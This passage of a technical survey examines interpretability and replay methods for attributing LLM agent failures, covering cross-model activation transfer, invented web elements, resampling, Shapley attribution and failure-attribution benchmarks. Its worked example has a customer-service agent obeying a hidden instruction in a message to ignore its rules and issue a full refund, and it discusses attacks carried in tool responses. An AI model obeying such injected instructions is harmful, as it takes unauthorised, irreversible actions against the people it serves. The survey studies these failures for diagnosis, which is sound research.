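To transfer an intervention between models, the researcher maps either a whole state or the difference between two states. If the mapping takes a state x to Mx + c, the constant c cancels in a difference, so a direction v in the first model becomes Mv in the second. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, fits such a mapping from a smaller model to a larger one using only harmless inputs. It first reduces each model's states to their main directions of variation, which could discard a direction along which the states hardly vary on those inputs.

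Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested how well such mappings work. They ran one model up to a middle or later layer and mapped its states into a second model, which finished the computation. GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium had a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Gemma-2-2B feeding Gemma-2-9B had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

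Chen and colleagues also mapped directions that make a Gemma model answer in another language. The mapped directions worked on average without further training, but some languages transferred nearly perfectly and others hardly at all. More common languages transferred better. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. All the model pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer, so tokens lined up automatically. Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions between language models in 2025, and Cheng and colleagues count that work among the positive findings.

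### A failed mapping or a site with no effect

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped states from Pythia-160M into layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own. They then tested Pythia-410M on 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

| What entered layer 16 | Correct answers (%) |
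|---|---|
| nothing (normal run) | 8.84 |
| the receiver's own states, put back unchanged | 8.84 |
| mapped states, replacing the receiver's | 0.25 |
| mapped states, rescaled to normal length | 0.76 |
| mapped states from other questions (383 questions) | 0.52 |
| random vectors of normal length | 0.00 |
| 1% of the mapped states, added to the receiver's | 9.26 |

The gain in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the receiver's states destroyed its ability to answer, even after rescaling. Reinserting the receiver's own states had no effect, so the software for inserting states did not cause the failure.

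A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, which leaves an error roughly a quarter as long as the state. The part of the state that distinguishes one question from another may be smaller than this error. Zhang and Xin also fitted the mapping to states scaled to a standard length, whereas Chen and colleagues used unscaled states. The failure may therefore come from this mapping rather than from the two models.

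The experiment was very unlikely to show a benefit. Both models saw the whole question, so the smaller model had no private information to pass on, and the receiver answered fewer than 9% of the questions correctly without help. The harm is good evidence against the mapping, but the lack of improvement from the 1% version is not, because even perfectly mapped states might not have helped.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher first needs an ordinary denoising patch at the chosen site in the receiver, with no mapping involved. If g is the output score,

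transfer = (g(mapped patch) − g(corrupted)) / (g(native patch) − g(corrupted))

The native patch uses the receiver's own clean state, and the mapped patch uses the other model's state for the same clean input. If the native patch has no effect, the ratio of the mapped effect to the native effect has a zero denominator, and the experiment can't test the mapping at that site. If the native patch works and the mapped one doesn't, either the mapping has failed or the other model never represented the information. Patching the same state within the other model can help distinguish these cases. Zhang and Xin's test with the receiver's own states can't replace the native patch, because it reinserted states from the same run and so had no change to measure. Chen and colleagues made the right comparison for steering by dividing the effect of each mapped direction by that of a direction learned in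 the receiver.

The audit already contains part of this comparison for C2C. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly when LatentMAS gave it a cache from another copy of itself, so it can use the pairs when they are in a suitable form. This suggests that the problem is C2C's learned conversion. But the two systems insert their caches differently, so a decisive test would keep C2C's insertion method and replace only the converted states with states Qwen3-8B computed from the same text.

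## Agent systems that exchange text and call tools

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a prompt, writes a thought or a tool call, receives the result (a web page, the output of a program or another agent's message), and continues with a longer prompt. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. Unlike agents that relay their caches, agents that exchange messages pass on only text and not their internal states, so several of the seven assumptions fail at once.

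### What a text interface breaks

Many agents run on hosted models, which a company operates on its own servers and which return only text, so the access assumption fails.

If the sender's weights are open, ordinary patching works inside the sender up to the words it writes. Let P(m) be the probability that it writes message m, and Y(m) the average outcome when the receiver gets m. Then

average outcome = Σ P(m) Y(m)

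where the sum runs over all possible messages. A patch in the sender changes this average only if it shifts probability between messages that lead to different results. Attribution patching cannot estimate the effect, for the same reason as with a retriever's choice of documents. Suppose a patch raises the probability of one word from 0.30 to 0.45, while its only rival falls from 0.70 to 0.55. A sender that always writes the likelier word produces the same message as before. A sender that samples writes the word 15 percentage points more often, which becomes visible only over many runs.

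Alignment fails once a word changes. If an agent searches for "Tesla dealers" instead of "used Tesla", the tool returns a different page, so the next prompt differs in length and content.

Agent runs are hard to repeat exactly, even without sampling. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the outputs of hosted models vary at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token. Rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests the server handles together. Small differences add up over a long trajectory. If each step of a rerun has a 95% probability of matching the recorded step, all 20 steps of a trajectory match in only 36% of reruns.

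The environment may not return to its earlier state before a second run either. A language model can process the same prompt twice, but an agent may have sent an email or issued a refund during the first run, and a live website may have changed on its own.

### Invented web elements

Within a single step, an agent is a language model with a prompt, so a researcher with open weights can still patch it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to explain one common failure this way. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of the actions the agent was allowed to choose. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, and the researchers counted these as invented. For example, when the task was to find a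 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, the agent tried to type into a search field that was not on the list instead of clicking a "Shop" link that was.

For the causal trace, they selected cases in which the agent invented an element whose name began with "Search". They added the noise to one part of the input at a time and measured the output probability of "Search".

| Where the noise was | Probability of "Search" with noise | Best recovery, whole state | Best recovery, attention | Best recovery, MLP |
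|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of the action's selector field | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| task description | 0.672 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| list of actions | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the action list contributes to the choice of "Search". The effect of adding noise to the list supports this, although the list is probably much longer than the other two spans, so the noise also damaged more of the prompt. The recovery of 0.360 adds little evidence because it came from layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, apparently at the token that produces "Search". Restoring the last layer's state at that token repairs the output by construction, as it does in GPT-2 XL. Consistent with this, 0.325 and 0.360 add up to about 0.69, close to the probability that the other two kinds of noise left almost unchanged. The trace therefore shows that the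 output depends on the list, but not where the model processes the list.

The corruption was often incomplete. In a separate test on valid actions, adding noise to the list changed the agent's choice only when the list was the sole source of the element's name. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the name and could recover it from its history.

Aghzal and colleagues also scaled the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks up or down. The best of more than 40 combinations turned 8.9% of invented actions into valid ones and 2.4% of valid actions into invented ones. Because the researchers selected the best of so many combinations, this modest result may be partly luck. When they amplified one MLP block tenfold, the agent produced invalid names, but these were often strings of meaningless characters, unlike the plausible "Search make, model, or keyword" that it invented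 without intervention.

A probe and a steering vector worked much better. A linear probe on layer 18, applied before the agent wrote its first word, distinguished steps that would end in an invented action from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then trained a probe on layer 17 at the start of the selector field and moved the state along the probe's direction. This made 85% of invented actions valid and 7% of valid actions invalid. If those rates held for all actions, steering would lower the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%, but it would have caused about half of those that remained. "Valid" means only that the action is on the list, so the agent may still have chosen a useless one.

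The steering vector's effect also depended on how the prompt formatted the list. When the researchers changed the list from JSON to numbered items, the same vector corrected only 58% of invented actions, so it probably represents the format as well as the tendency to invent actions. These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might use the list differently.

To create matched prompts for patching without noise, Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list and ran the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases. At the next step, the two runs chose the same element in just 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.52, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that states from later steps cannot be meaningfully swapped.

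### A step in place of a state

In replay, a researcher takes a recorded trajectory, changes one step, and lets the agent continue from there. This does not require matching positions or access to internal states.

| | Activation patching | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher replaces | an internal state | a thought, message, tool call or tool result |
| What stays as recorded | states that do not depend on the patch | all earlier steps |
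| What runs again | the rest of the forward pass | all later steps, including tools and other agents |
| Output measure | a probability or logit difference | the share of reruns that succeed |
| Smallest site | a neuron or attention head | part of a message |

Correcting a step in a failed run corresponds to denoising, and inserting an error into a successful run corresponds to noising. Later steps in the original and changed runs don't have to match, because the researcher compares only the final outcomes. But each measurement needs many reruns, and the researcher has to restore the environment to its state before the changed step.

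### Resampling a step

Shah's method treats an agent run as a causal model. At step k, the agent reads s_k, which includes its instructions and the whole conversation so far, and draws an action a_k from its policy π, meaning the model with its settings:

a_k ~ π(· | s_k)

A tool then returns a result, and at the end a function scores the whole run between 0 and 1. Shah defines five interventions: redrawing the action from the same policy, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool result, editing the history, and switching to another model from step k onwards.

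Drawing again is the basis of the method. It introduces no correction from outside and tests only whether the agent might have acted differently. For a failed run, the effect of step k is

effect(k) = 1 − P(failure | step k drawn again)

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction half the time and always carries out its decision.

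| Step drawn again | Steps that run again | Probability of the wrong refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. look up the order | 1–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. decide to refund | 2–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. issue the refund | 3–4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4. write the confirmation | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision, because repeating the lookup also repeats the decision. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example, that step is the decision, because repeating any later step no longer prevents the refund.

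The rule finds the last opportunity to avoid the failure, which may not be where the failure began. If the agent in the example refused to issue the refund in 2% of reruns, 20 reruns would usually contain no refusals, but with 1,000 the interval would exclude zero and the rule would select step 3 instead. The selected step can therefore change with the number of reruns even though the agent stays the same.

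Resampling also misses errors that an agent always makes. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, all four effects would be zero. The researcher would then have to use one of the other interventions, such as removing the instruction from the message.

Precise estimates require many reruns. If 10 of 20 reruns fail, the 95% Wilson interval that Shah uses for proportions extends from about 0.30 to 0.70. Running 20 continuations from each step of a 30-step trajectory requires 9,300 new steps if every continuation ends at step 30, as the original did.

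### Dividing the blame between two steps

When a failure needs two errors, no single-step score divides the responsibility correctly. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with a probability of 0.3 when the agent draws it again. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in set S keep their recorded, wrong actions and the agent draws the others again:

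v(neither) = 0.09, v(one of them) = 0.3, v(both) = 1

Together, the two recorded errors raise the probability of failure by 0.91. If the researcher redraws one step and keeps the other wrong, the redrawn step's effect is 0.7, and the two steps' effects add up to 1.4. If the researcher instead redraws both steps and then restores one recorded error, that error's effect is 0.21, and the two errors' effects add up to 0.42.

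Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the recorded steps could be put back. Here the value for each step is

(0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455

and the two values add up to 0.91. The difference between 0.7 and 0.21 is the interaction effect of 0.49, and each step receives half of it. The same rule would divide the total effect of 0.8 in the earlier example of a question and a message into 0.35 for the question and 0.45 for the message. The equal split is a convention, so it does not show that either step contributed half of the interaction in any physical sense.

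The calculation also requires combinations that may never occur in practice. For example, the agent may look up a different order in an earlier step while a later step keeps its recorded refund. This is the agent equivalent of a hybrid internal state, and the model may respond to it unusually.

Shah tested both estimators on small artificial causal models with known answers. In a model with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In another model, the point-of-commitment rule found the decisive middle step. These tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but not that they are accurate on real agent failures. The demonstrations with agents used simulated tools.

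### One success among several tries

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace a step with a correction instead of another sample. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K small corrections. The method inserts each proposal, recomputes the later steps, and checks whether the task now succeeds. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS = 1 if at least one of the K replacements leads to success, otherwise 0

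If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

The score has no allowance for chance. If a rerun succeeds with probability p whatever happens at the chosen step, a harmless step still scores 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p = 0.2, a harmless step has a 20% chance of scoring 1 with one try, 49% with three, 67% with five and 89% with ten. With three tries per step, about five of ten harmless steps would score 1. More tries make an average more accurate. But they can only raise this score, never lower it, so they add false positives. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the agent resamples the later steps on each try.

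Bonagiri and colleagues used three tries in their main experiments. Their method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks, from 21.9% for difficult web searches to 52.4% for school maths. They report that usually only one or two steps in a repaired run scored 1, and they interpret this as evidence that failures are local. Their maths data suggest otherwise. In a test with five tries on 100 failed runs, 615 of 825 steps, or about six per run, had at least two successful replacements. This fits better with many steps being able to score 1 than with a single faulty step.

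Another reason for doubt is that the researchers ran the later steps only for programming tasks. For the other three sets, a language model predicted how the altered run would have ended. Checkers manually reviewed 30 repairs from each of the two search benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of the cases they could judge.

The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the success rate per proposal fell from 63% to 41% on the difficult web searches and from 65% to 59% on medical searches. It hardly changed for maths and rose for programming. On the search tasks, some corrections may have worked because they added information the agent had never found. Such a correction can give a step a score of 1 even if the step contained no mistake.

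The score's reported precision, 68% to 84%, is hard to interpret. A step is flagged only if some replacement leads to success, and a flagged step counts as correct under the same condition, so the precision should be 100%. The lower values could mean that some successes did not recur on a second test, which would be a sign of the chance effect that the score ignores.

The success rate after correcting a step is informative when researchers compare it with the rate after replaying the original step. If 20% of reruns succeed with the original step and 25% succeed with the correction, the correction raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, regardless of how often at least one of several corrected reruns succeeds.

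### Naming the failing step

In most benchmarks for failure attribution, a model uses the record of a failed run to predict which step was responsible. The benchmark compares this prediction with a label and does not run the agent again. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model predicts that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it predicts the right agent, even if it predicts the wrong step.

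*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark and compared three ways for a model to find the error in a record: reading all of it at once, repeatedly halving it, and judging one step at a time. The table gives each method's lowest and highest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| whole record at once | 51–55 | 4–14 |
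| repeated halving | 30–52 | 7–24 |
| one step at a time | 26–35 | 7–26 |

Bonagiri and colleagues report a best overall step accuracy of 14.2%. Reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent, but reading it in smaller parts usually worked better for finding the step. This suggests that the model needed the full context but had trouble locating a detail in a long text.

Later benchmarks relax the requirement of a single exact answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports step accuracy with a tolerance, which accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the label. This helps when the label is slightly off, but not when the failure could have been prevented at either of two distant steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps per run and uses a language model to rate the explanations from 1 to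 10. The ranking of the tested models stayed much the same with three different judges, although judges that agree can still share a bias.

The Who&When Pro benchmark gets its 12,326 labels by intervention, replaying the start of a run, inserting one error and letting the run continue, as described in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). The location of the inserted error is certain, but inserted errors may not resemble those that agents make by themselves.

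A method can also score well on labels by always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which this rule was right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. Who&When probably did not have this weakness, since a rule that accurate would have far outperformed the best method reported for it.

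### Scoring a diagnosis by the repair

ReplayRCA replaces the label with a rerun. A model reads a failed run, then names a step t and a replacement action a′. The benchmark restores the environment to its state before t, executes a′, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the agent's original action a_t. The score is

causal repair = success rate with a′ − success rate with a_t

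This comparison supplies the control that CausalFlow lacks. The environment is an artificial online shop that always responds the same way, and the software checks that every earlier tool result is identical before making the change. The software also discards free text, such as the stated reason for a refund, so the diagnosing model cannot use the action to send instructions to the agent.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that had recurred in repeated attempts. When they replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund, the agent succeeded in 3.5% of continuations, compared with 27.7% at randomly chosen steps. Choosing runs with a low success rate at one step evidently does not guarantee a low rate at others. If every step had a 27.7% chance of success per try, 62% of harmless steps would receive a CausalFlow score of 1 after three tries.

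Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and raising it improved Haiku's result to 47.4 points. All the models left the same five failures unrepaired.

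One case shows how much the exact choice of step matters. An agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and the agent failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with the original refund. With only five continuations, each one changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so the result for a single case is only a rough estimate.

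A model's agreement with other models about which step failed was a poor predictor of how well it repaired failures. Canale and Soulis labelled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth in causal repair. The rank correlation between the two measures across all models was 0.43. The last-step shortcut did not work here either. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step, its causal repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

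A high score still does not identify the original cause, because a later action can compensate for an earlier mistake. The failures also come from small models in a single artificial environment that can be restored exactly, which would be impossible on a live website.

### The same path or the same distribution

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The standard requires an executed counterfactual, in which the researcher restores an intermediate state, changes only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and lets the same agent continue. A judgement based on reading the record would count only if the researcher had validated that method against executed counterfactuals.

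They illustrate the problem with records from a safety benchmark. Responses from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of unsafe actions, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used service responses, so the first figure does not by itself show that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the records did not show that the route of the attack made any difference.

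The proposal distinguishes four ways to change a history:

- correcting its errors
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary

Each change leaves the environment as it was. This isolates the effect of what the agent reads, but the history and the environment can then contradict each other. If the agent has already issued a wrong refund, a corrected history will no longer match the actual accounts. Measuring the mistake's total effect requires restarting from a point before it happened. The environment alone can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when every task started from a correct version of the program and 36.5%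 when agents inherited the results of their earlier work.

The standard also requires a replay certificate, which measures how closely restored runs match the original when nothing has been changed. The kind of certificate required depends on the claim. Pathwise replay reproduces the same sequence of events, so a researcher can compare one run with a change to one run without it. If the replay is distributional, it reproduces only the probabilities of outcomes, and the researcher has to compare many runs with the change to many without it.

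Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested pathwise replay in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. A fixed program replaced the language model. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored them, and counted how many runs diverged from the original.

| Comparison | Diverged, 5% tool failures | Diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| fresh run with the same random seed and the original | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
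| restored copy and the original | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| five restored copies with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| restored copy with the random generator's position and the original | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were identical byte for byte, but they did not include the position of the random number generator. All five copies therefore restarted from the same wrong position and matched each other. A researcher who compared only the copies would have concluded that replay worked. The final grade never differed because the program kept retrying failed tools, so the experiment does not show how often such errors would change a conclusion about a real agent.

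Hosted models may make pathwise replay impossible. The researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of responses matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs from one service are too few to estimate how often hosted models' responses differ, but they show that a fixed seed does not guarantee identical responses.

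Researchers can still use distributional replay, but it requires many runs. Suppose a researcher uses the same kind of equivalence test as the audit of relayed caches to show that restored and original runs have success rates within five percentage points of each other. If the true rate is near 50%, this takes about 540 runs of each kind, even if the two observed rates are identical.

None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including those of Shah and of Bonagiri and colleagues, provides the certificate its claims would need. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard is also untested as a whole, because neither of their experiments applies all of it to a failing agent.

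### Inside the failing step

Even a perfect replay depends only on the text each model outputs for each prompt. Two models with the same output probabilities for every prompt would produce the same replay results even if one computed the decision to issue a refund in its early layers and the other in its late layers, so no number of reruns could reveal that difference.

In the web-element study, replay could test whether the agent stops inventing a search field when a researcher edits its history or rewrites the action list. It could not show whether the model failed to represent the real actions or represented them but gave more weight to a familiar one. Both explanations concern states within a single model call. If the model has open weights, a researcher can hold the prompt constant at the step identified by replay and patch activations within that call. If the model is hosted, the researcher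 can trace the cause only as far as the text of that step.
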